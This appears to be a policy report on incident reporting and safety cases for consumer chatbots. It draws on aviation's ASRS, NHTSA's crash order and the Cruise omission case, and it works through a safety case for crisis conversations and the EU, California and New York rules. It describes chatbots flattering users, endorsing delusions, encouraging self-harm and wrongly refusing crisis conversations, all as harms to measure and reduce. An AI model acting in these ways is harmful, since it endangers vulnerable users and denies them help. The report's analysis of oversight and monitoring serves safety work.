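Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

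### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, helps fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it. Anyone may send in a report. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, 53% came from airline and air taxi pilots, and most of the rest from private pilots and cabin crew.

NASA receives the reports because it cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, as the FAA can. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude may have broken an FAA rule, and few pilots would volunteer such a mistake to the agency that could punish them for it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for the reports, and NASA will not release anything that might identify the people involved.

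Reporters also get some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days.

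The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with the names attached.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report becomes a warning:

1. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen the report within five working days.
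2. If it describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can fix the problem.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of reporting. It then adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not think the area was in use. NASA cannot order such changes and depends on others to make them.

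NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable, so the case for the system depends on the hazards that people fixed after an alert.

### A compulsory system: crashes of automated vehicles

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), chose a different approach for automated vehicles. Since 2021 it has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. A company has five days to report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds beforehand and the crash:

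- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- involved a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- set off an air bag
- led to a vehicle being towed away, if the automated vehicle was one that can drive itself.

Companies report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly. The five-day deadline for more serious crashes starts when the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified news story or a lawsuit. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

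NHTSA publishes the reports, with some redactions, and uses them to look for defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect total mileage and cautioned that the order is not designed for comparing companies. Like many chatbot statistics, the order's data therefore include a count of failures but not the exposure needed to calculate a rate.

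### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to findings that Cruise later published. Staff met NHTSA by video that day and tried to show a recording, but the part with the dragging did not play, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left it out of the one-day report on 3 October and the ten-day report on 11 October, and first described it in writing on 3 November. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, so the regulator held the evidence for a month while the official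 account of the crash was wrong.

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024), to investigate. The firm found no intent to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a more serious charge, providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise paid $500,000 and prosecutors deferred the case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

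Cruise had already agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million, but losing its business probably hurt the company more. Newsday reports that California revoked its licence, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars.

Cruise was not candid despite its legal duty to report, but because of that duty, prosecutors had a false statement to charge. The case also shows why a regulator should ask for the raw record as well as the company's description of it. The raw record matters even more for chatbots, because NHTSA can check crash reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, while a chatbot conversation usually has no witness except the user.

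### Seven design choices

ASRS and the crash order differ in almost every respect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) breaks such differences down into seven design choices, drawn from a review of incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table compares the two systems on each choice.

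| Design choice | Main options | ASRS | Crash order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Companies, to their regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Crashes |
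| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Publication, investigation, possible recall |

The fourth choice is easiest to see with a chatbot. A chatbot's tendency to flatter users is a hazard. The hazard becomes a situation when someone in a manic episode starts talking to the chatbot. If the chatbot then endorses a delusion but the user comes to no harm, that is a near miss. If the user ends up in hospital, it is a harm event.

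People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them, but a reporting system without penalties cannot hold a company responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest that AI may need separate ones, such as a protected channel for learning and a public complaints channel that can lead to audits.

Compulsory reporting can change how companies behave. One study found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% in US states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about breaches. A chatbot law that covered only "confirmed" harm would create a similar loophole, because a developer can rarely confirm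 what happened to a user.

Compulsory systems also tend to cover only severe harm, which leaves out most of the incidents people could learn from. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Voluntary systems can collect reports of harmless incidents if people trust them. Anonymity helps with trust but makes it hard to ask follow-up questions, so ASRS keeps the reporter's name only until its analysts have finished with the report.

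Copying ASRS has failed before. NASA runs a similar system for the railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and keep technical details secret. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Members of Congress have introduced bills to create or explore voluntary AI reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency which, like NASA in aviation, does not regulate the companies that would report to it.

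### What the AI incident databases can count

For now, most public information about AI incidents comes from databases built largely on news coverage. Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors filter and publish them. In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents and classifies them. Both overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and both often lack the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat.

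*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tests what can be learned from these databases about chatbots and self-harm. It begins with a precise question in four parts:

- Subject: conversations between US users and conversational AI systems
- Opportunity: the user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- Risk event: the system encourages these thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them
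- Timeframe: each calendar year, here 2024 and 2025.

The researchers used a language model to search both databases for matches and checked the results by hand.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

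The large jump in the second row comes almost entirely from two entries. One was an assessment of chatbot characters that promote various harms, and the other was an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures exposure. Of the 12 entries from 2025, only six described individual people, and three others were safety tests. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed repeated and general stories.

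Even perfectly sorted entries could not answer the question. A rise in the count may mean that chatbots became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that journalists and lawyers paid more attention. The question is also about harmful responses, which seldom make the news unless somebody is hurt.

The researchers therefore made a second estimate from usage figures and OpenAI's published data. It puts relevant conversations at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and harmful responses at 2.4 million and 4 million. The failure rate would then have fallen from 60% to 33%, while the number of failures grew. (The paper inverts the ratio of the two changes, printing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55. The correct calculation, 1.7/3 ≈ 0.57, supports the same conclusion.) The researchers classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and give that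 label a probability of 59%.

The absolute numbers are not credible. They come from applying the scores from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to all conversations about suicide, which probably makes the failure rate far too high. The trend could still be right if the error inflates both years equally. The researchers conclude that studying such private harms requires surveys and data from the companies.

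### A chatbot incident report, field by field

A good report on a single case would record what the news stories leave out. In an invented example, a woman reports that her brother became manic while talking to a chatbot that told him he had a secret mission.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 days in hospital with mania; now recovering | User, family or doctor |
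| Other possible causes | A manic episode in 2021; very little sleep that week | User, family or doctor |
| What the chatbot wrote | Endorsed the mission 23 times; suggested a doctor once | User or developer, from the chat log |
| Length of conversation | 1,900 messages over 11 days | User or developer, from the chat log |
| Model version | Build of 2 March; new build from day 6 | Developer only |
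| System prompt | Text of the standing instructions on each day | Developer only |
| Memory | On; notes about the mission reached the model in seven later conversations | User for the setting; developer only for what reached the model |
| Flags raised | Two, on days 4 and 9 | Developer only |
| Response to flags | Nobody read the first; a reviewer dismissed the second | Developer only |
| Similar cases | 40 flagged conversations per million on this build | Developer only |

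Only the developer can fill in the fields that explain the failure. The version and the system prompt could show whether a change on day 6 made the chatbot more agreeable. OpenAI's first remedy for the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a new system prompt, so two people using the same model a day apart could have had different conversations. The flags and the company's response to them show whether it failed to detect the danger or detected it and did nothing. The last field provides the exposure data that crash reports lack.

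The developer, however, seldom knows the outcome, so the two halves of the report have to come from different people. A shared case number would let an investigator match the halves. If another company built the app on the developer's model, that company would have to supply the system prompt. NHTSA's order already allows for incomplete knowledge, since companies report what they know by the deadline and update it later.

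Most users will complain to the company first, if they complain at all. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A company's complaint form should therefore ask about the outcome and attach the technical fields automatically.

The same form would work for near misses, with "no known harm" as the outcome. An employee who found that nobody had read a flag for a week could report it before anyone was hurt.

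### Lawsuits and private conversations

Companies can object that such a report would help the people suing them. A statement that nobody read the first flag would be valuable evidence for a family's lawyers. Fear of liability deters reporting. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving the most useful fields on the form empty.

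Several protections could reduce this fear. Wei and Heim discuss giving people who report voluntarily limited protection from liability, and removing identifying details before sharing reports. They also advise lawmakers to settle in advance whether courts can obtain reports and how competition law applies when rival companies share safety information. They suggest penalties for failing to file compulsory reports.

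If incident reports were protected too broadly, a company could keep evidence from being used against it by putting it in a report. Aviation's protection is narrower. The FAA cannot use what a pilot tells NASA, but it can still investigate with evidence from elsewhere, and accidents are not protected. Under a similar rule for chatbots, nobody could use a near-miss report against the company that filed it, but courts could still obtain the underlying chat logs and records of flags. Companies would have to report deaths and serious injuries through a separate system, with deadlines like those the EU, California and New York have set for some AI incidents.

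Lawsuits are a poor substitute for incident reports because manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. A family that sues may learn what went wrong without other users hearing of it.

ASRS shields pilots from their regulator, but a reviewer at an AI company is more likely to fear being dismissed, so employees need a different kind of protection. Removing the reviewer's name from a report may not be enough, because the reviewer could still be identified if only a handful of colleagues saw a particular flag.

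The privacy objection is harder to answer. A pilot's report typically covers a few minutes at work, whereas a chat log can contain months of someone's thoughts about their health, their marriage and suicide, and details about other people who never agreed to be included. Deleting names does not make such a log anonymous if it describes an unusual delusion and a hospital stay.

One answer is to publish only the coded fields, such as the model version, the number of flags and the type of outcome, and to let investigators read the log under a duty of confidentiality, with the user's consent where possible. NHTSA's crash data shows a weakness of this approach. Companies may ask the agency to keep the written narrative confidential, and Cruise left the dragging out of that narrative. Investigators would therefore have to check the coded fields against the log before publication.

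Destroying the original report, as NASA does, would protect users best, but nobody could then recheck a disputed case. That may be acceptable for a near miss once an analyst has finished with it, but after a death, the family and the courts may need the log for years.

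## Safety cases: a written argument that a chatbot is safe enough

In a safety case, the developer sets out before release why it expects failures to be rare enough, so that others can challenge its reasoning. AI developers have begun to borrow the idea from British nuclear and offshore regulation.

### Piper Alpha and the British regulators

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The best-known push for them came later, after an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people.

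Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform had no procedure for handing over between shifts. Workers often ignored the permit system for dangerous jobs. Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* counts 106 recommendations in Cullen's report, including compulsory safety cases and a transfer of enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

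Regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case for every installation. Each case had to show that the operator managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, operators could not legally run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of that year. Managers at the 21 companies surveyed generally supported the idea of safety cases, though many found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for identical installations. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. HSE also reported a substantial fall in risk,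 but its risk study used figures from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases, so the result partly reflected how safe the operators believed they were.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects a safety case to link its claims to evidence through arguments (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, a record or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part authors most easily leave out.

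*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The writer of the safety case first has to define which pump, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" means. The writer then splits the top claim into one claim for each hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The splitting continues until each remaining claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

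Safety arguments of this kind are never proof, so a good author also records what would overturn them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a detailed example for a coding agent, with a list of "defeaters", which are things that could undo each claim. Because the example supports a decision to fund further work, the argument is only that a case for deployment could be made once the planned controls and evidence exist. This more limited argument is a useful option for a developer early in a project.

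### Health software and advanced AI

The English NHS requires a clinical safety case for health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a log of hazards, rate each by severity and likelihood, and write a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 requires the hospital or clinic that installs the software to do the same for its own setting. A registered clinician trained in risk management must oversee the work under each standard. DCB0160 would suit chatbots well, because a company that builds an app on someone else's model can add hazards that the model's developer never sees. But both standards cover software for health and care services, so they don't apply when a patient uses ChatGPT at home.

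The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models, has published templates and sketches of safety cases for advanced AI. In one, the developer makes an "inability" argument by showing that a model is not capable of a dangerous cyberattack. Another covers control, which means safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to cause harm. Only the second resembles what a consumer chatbot needs, because any fluent chatbot is capable of encouraging a suicidal user.

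Safety engineers have criticized this work. Feakins and colleagues point to a template that has no argument linking the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They also object that AI researchers tend to write the safety case at release, as if aircraft were safe because they had not crashed in tests. In aviation, the safety case also rests on careful decisions made during design.

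No developer appears to have published a safety case for a consumer chatbot. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", but it deals with training runs for the company's most advanced models. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It mentions that Jasmine Wang "co-led the safety cases program" at OpenAI but does not describe what the programme produced.

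### A worked case for crisis conversations

Suppose a developer wants to defend this claim: in crisis conversations, the assistant encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000.

The safety case first has to define its terms. "The assistant" is one build of the model with a fixed system prompt and fixed memory settings, used by adults, in English, in the company's own app. A "crisis conversation" is one in which the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, under a written definition that clinicians can apply. "Encourages" includes approving of a plan, talking the user out of seeking help, and helping with a farewell note. A looser definition would make the claim easier to defend but less useful.

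The claim then splits into four, with invented numbers:

1. Model: it drafts an encouraging reply in fewer than 1 in 5,000 crisis conversations.
2. Detector: a classifier that reads each draft before the user does catches at least 98% of these.
3. Response: when the detector flags a draft, the app withholds it and sends a safe reply with a route to human help, at least 98% of the time.
4. Monitoring: if the failure rate in use triples, staff will know within a week and can restore the previous version.

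An encouraging reply reaches the user if the model drafts one and either the detector or the response fails:

0.0002 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0000079

That is 0.8 in 100,000, just under the limit. The calculation does not include monitoring, but monitoring limits how long the developer can remain mistaken.

Testing the parts separately looks cheap. By the rule of three, the first claim needs 15,000 conversations without a failure, and the second and third need 150 harmful drafts each. But the multiplication holds only if the detector does as well on this model's own bad drafts as on the ones in its test, and both may overlook the same veiled hint. If the detector caught only 90% of the drafts that matter, the rate would be

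0.0002 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0000236

or 2.4 in 100,000, more than twice the limit. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which examined 20,000 real conversations with a purpose-built mental health chatbot, likewise warns that every safety layer makes errors and that these can compound. There is a statistical cost too. Three claims that each hold with 95% confidence are only sure to hold together with 85% confidence.

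The developer therefore has to test the whole product as well. With no failures, this takes 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 representative conversations. An automated judge would have to mark them, and it will overlook some failures. If p is the true failure rate and the judge notices a share d of failures, it reports one in a share p × d of conversations. A clean run of n conversations then shows that p × d is below 3/n, so

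p < 3 / (d × n)

A judge that misses a fifth of failures (d = 0.8) raises the requirement to 375,000 conversations. But the detection rate is an estimate. If clinicians show the judge 100 known failures and it catches 80, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, and the developer would need about 417,000 conversations. Those known failures would probably come from older or deliberately weakened models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

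### What would reopen the case

Hawkins separates two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a string of harmful replies. An undercutting challenge removes the reason for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true. An example is evidence that the simulated users were far more explicit than real ones. The last row of the table is an undercutting challenge.

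| Claim | What would defeat it | Observation in use that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Model rarely drafts encouragement | A type of conversation missing from the tests, such as a role-play lasting weeks | A confirmed failure of a type the tests did not include |
| Detector catches the drafts | It overlooks the same hints as the model | Users or families report harmful replies that carry no flag |
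| Response works | The helpline is wrong for the user's country, or the user rephrases and gets the original reply | A flagged draft reaches a user |
| Monitoring is fast enough | Temporary chats are invisible to it, or nobody reads the flags | The company first hears of a grave failure from a lawyer or journalist |
| Tests resemble real use and the judge is accurate | Simulated users are too explicit, or the judge misses more than a fifth of failures | Clinicians reading a random sample find failures the judge passed |

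A new model, system prompt or memory feature should also reopen the case, because the developer defined the assistant as one fixed build.

One failure in use would not refute the main claim. With a million crisis conversations a week, a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a week, of which the judge would find about eight. The developer therefore needs a threshold for reopening the case that ordinary variation would rarely reach. Suppose the threshold is 16 failures confirmed by staff in a week. At the permitted rate, chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate tripled, the count would reach the threshold in more than 95% of weeks, as the fourth claim requires. Staff could handle the reviews, since a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give them about 1,000 false flags a week to read. But if the classifier that picks out crisis conversations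 misses the less obvious ones, the count will leave out any failures in them.

### What testing cannot show

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, sets out the limits of testing for software that must almost never fail. Flight controls, for example, should fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test. Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by running several separately written programs side by side, so that a disaster would require them all to fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that the benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and that confirming this would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to multiplying the error rates of a model and its detector to estimate how often both will fail.

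Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. A chatbot that has handled 300,000 crisis conversations without failing therefore has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 300,000, which take about two days at a million a week.

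The chatbot claim is far more modest than one in a billion, and developers could run enough tests to support it. They would need about six times as many tests as the conversations Transluce ran on 77 model variants. A target of 1 in 10 million would require 30 million tests for every new version, and developers would probably have to give up on showing directly that they had met it.

Getting 300,000 independent tests is harder than getting 300,000 conversations. Suppose the developer uses 157 simulated users, as Transluce did, and runs about 1,911 conversations with each. Conversations with the same simulated user tend to go well or badly together. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this:

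effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of conversations per user and r is how strongly they are correlated. With r at only 0.01, the 300,000 conversations are worth about 15,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. Writing more users would help much more than running more conversations with the same ones.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of combining all these doubts into a single figure, such as "90% confident that the case holds", gives trustworthy results. Proponents of these methods mostly offer an example in which the answer looks plausible.

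### Nimrod and "paper safety"

A safety case can also make things worse by reassuring people who ought to be worried. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. This danger dated from the aircraft's design, and a safety case completed the year before the accident should have identified it.

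Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer how many remained. The Ministry of Defence team then rated the fire hazard tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports.

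In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write the safety case and that few there knew it existed.

The developer of a popular chatbot may make the same assumption, because it can point to billions of conversations and a handful of known deaths. A policy team could easily write the safety case without involving the people who know most about the chatbot's failures, such as the reviewers who read flagged chats and the support staff who answer users like Allan Brooks.

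Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins summarises her main objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that agrees with them. They often write the case when the design is finished and too expensive to change. Producing the document can also become the goal. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write.

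### How defenders answer

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a serious worry, but reject the premise that people write safety cases only at the end of development. In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson says that mature systems such as Britain's had already adopted most of what she recommends. Wilkinson also concedes that we lack good evidence on whether safety cases work, since major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them short and have front-line staff help write them.

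Hawkins proposes that authors look for challenges after every step of the argument, while the design can still change. For the chatbot, someone would have to try to disprove the detector claim before anyone relied on it, and the case would record every attempt, including successful ones.

QinetiQ was only nominally independent, so a chatbot developer should give its independent reviewers more than a document to sign. The reviewers could choose some of the test conversations themselves, read a random sample of what the judge passed, and publish any disagreement. The safety case's author would still be biased but would no longer control all the evidence.

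The third remedy is to update the case from live data. A chatbot has an advantage over an oil platform here, because live use overtakes the 300,000 tests within days. The data also come from real users, which removes the doubt about simulated ones, though the doubt about the judge remains. But those users bear the risk of the experiment. A staged release to 1% of users exposes fewer people but yields only 10,000 crisis conversations a week, so reaching 300,000 would take 30 weeks, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. A sensible compromise is to release in stages and claim less at first, for instance 1 in 3,000 after the first clean week, then tighten the claim as the evidence grows.

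### Who decides what is safe enough

The argument so far does not justify setting the limit at 1 in 100,000. At a million crisis conversations a week, that limit permits about 520 encouraging replies a year, and a bereaved family is unlikely to find that acceptable.

British regulators require an operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", rather than relying on a fixed number alone. The operator may stop only when the next measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Suppose a second detector would halve the 520 failures for $5 million a year. That is about $19,000 for each encouraging reply prevented, and a large developer would struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate, so it would have to add the detector even though it already met its target.

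Someone also has to accept the risk that remains. Offshore, the operator writes the safety case and HSE decides whether to accept it, but the developer of a general chatbot usually does both. Some new chatbot laws require risk assessments, but a company that assesses its own risks can still choose how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues say regulators and users should help decide how much to tolerate. For crisis conversations, that would mean including people who have been suicidal. They may judge quite differently from a company's lawyers whether the risk of a bad reply is worse than having nobody to talk to.

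A safety case can also compare the chatbot with an alternative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments among the recognised types, but the result depends heavily on the alternative chosen. A new version may do well against a sycophantic predecessor but poorly against a trained helpline volunteer. Comparing the chatbot with no chatbot at all is most relevant to whether the product should exist, but it is also the hardest comparison to make. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and notes that many users turn to them for emotional support. Without a chatbot, some of these people would call a friend or a doctor, and others would tell nobody. The clinical studies so far lack that comparison, so a developer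 cannot honestly claim that its product prevents more deaths than it causes.

The worked claim does not cover the harm a chatbot can do by refusing to talk. A chatbot that ended every crisis conversation at the first mention of suicide would meet the claim, because it would never encourage anyone. Suppose a stricter filter cuts replies that encourage suicide from 10 to 5 per million crisis conversations but raises the number of users it wrongly cuts off from 1,000 to 20,000. If one in 1,000 of those users would otherwise have contacted a helpline or a relative, the filter prevents five bad replies but loses 19 contacts with help. The filter is worth using only if a bad reply does at least about four times as much harm as a lost contact. The safety case therefore needs a second claim that limits wrongful refusals, with its own tests.

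According to *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), Australia's medicines regulator has given developers a similar choice: stop people from seeking health support through general chatbots, or show that the chatbots are safe for it. The paper argues for the second option and says developers should justify a chatbot's values, training and oversight together. It also warns that current safeguards concentrate on acute crises and overlook slower harms, such as dependence on the chatbot. A developer could meet the 1 in 100,000 limit every week while its users gradually stopped confiding in anyone else, so a safety case would need a separate claim about dependence, measured over months.

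## Serious-incident rules for general-purpose models: the EU, California and New York

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to a regulator. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Only the EU's rules cover the death of a single user after ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

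### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definition covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
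- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to count as a serious incident, even if the system did not malfunction. The word "indirectly" could also cover harm that results from a person's own decision, such as suicide.

The duty to report comes from two parts of the Act separate from the definition, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

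### High-risk systems: duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 sets out the Act's version of post-market surveillance. It requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow a written plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for that plan.

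Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of consumers' rights across several countries. The first report may be incomplete.

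The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule would matter to chatbot developers because the quickest remedy for a bad update is to replace it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Such a rule would have allowed the withdrawal, but OpenAI would have had to inform the regulator first.

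These duties have no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending regulation does not name Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions, so formally they already apply. But it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until those apply, no system counts as high-risk for monitoring or reporting. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the later dates for the reporting duty. Most systems already on sale by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

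Even after 2028, Article 73 will not normally cover a general chatbot, because homework, conversation and advice are not on the list of high-risk uses. A therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device could be high-risk, but its provider would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Deaths would still fall under medical-device law.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 for comment in September 2025, almost eight weeks after its legal deadline (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it does not directly help their developers meet the serious-incident duty that already applies to them (European Commission, 2025).

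### General-purpose models: the duty that applies now

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health. It presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This group includes the models behind the leading chatbots.

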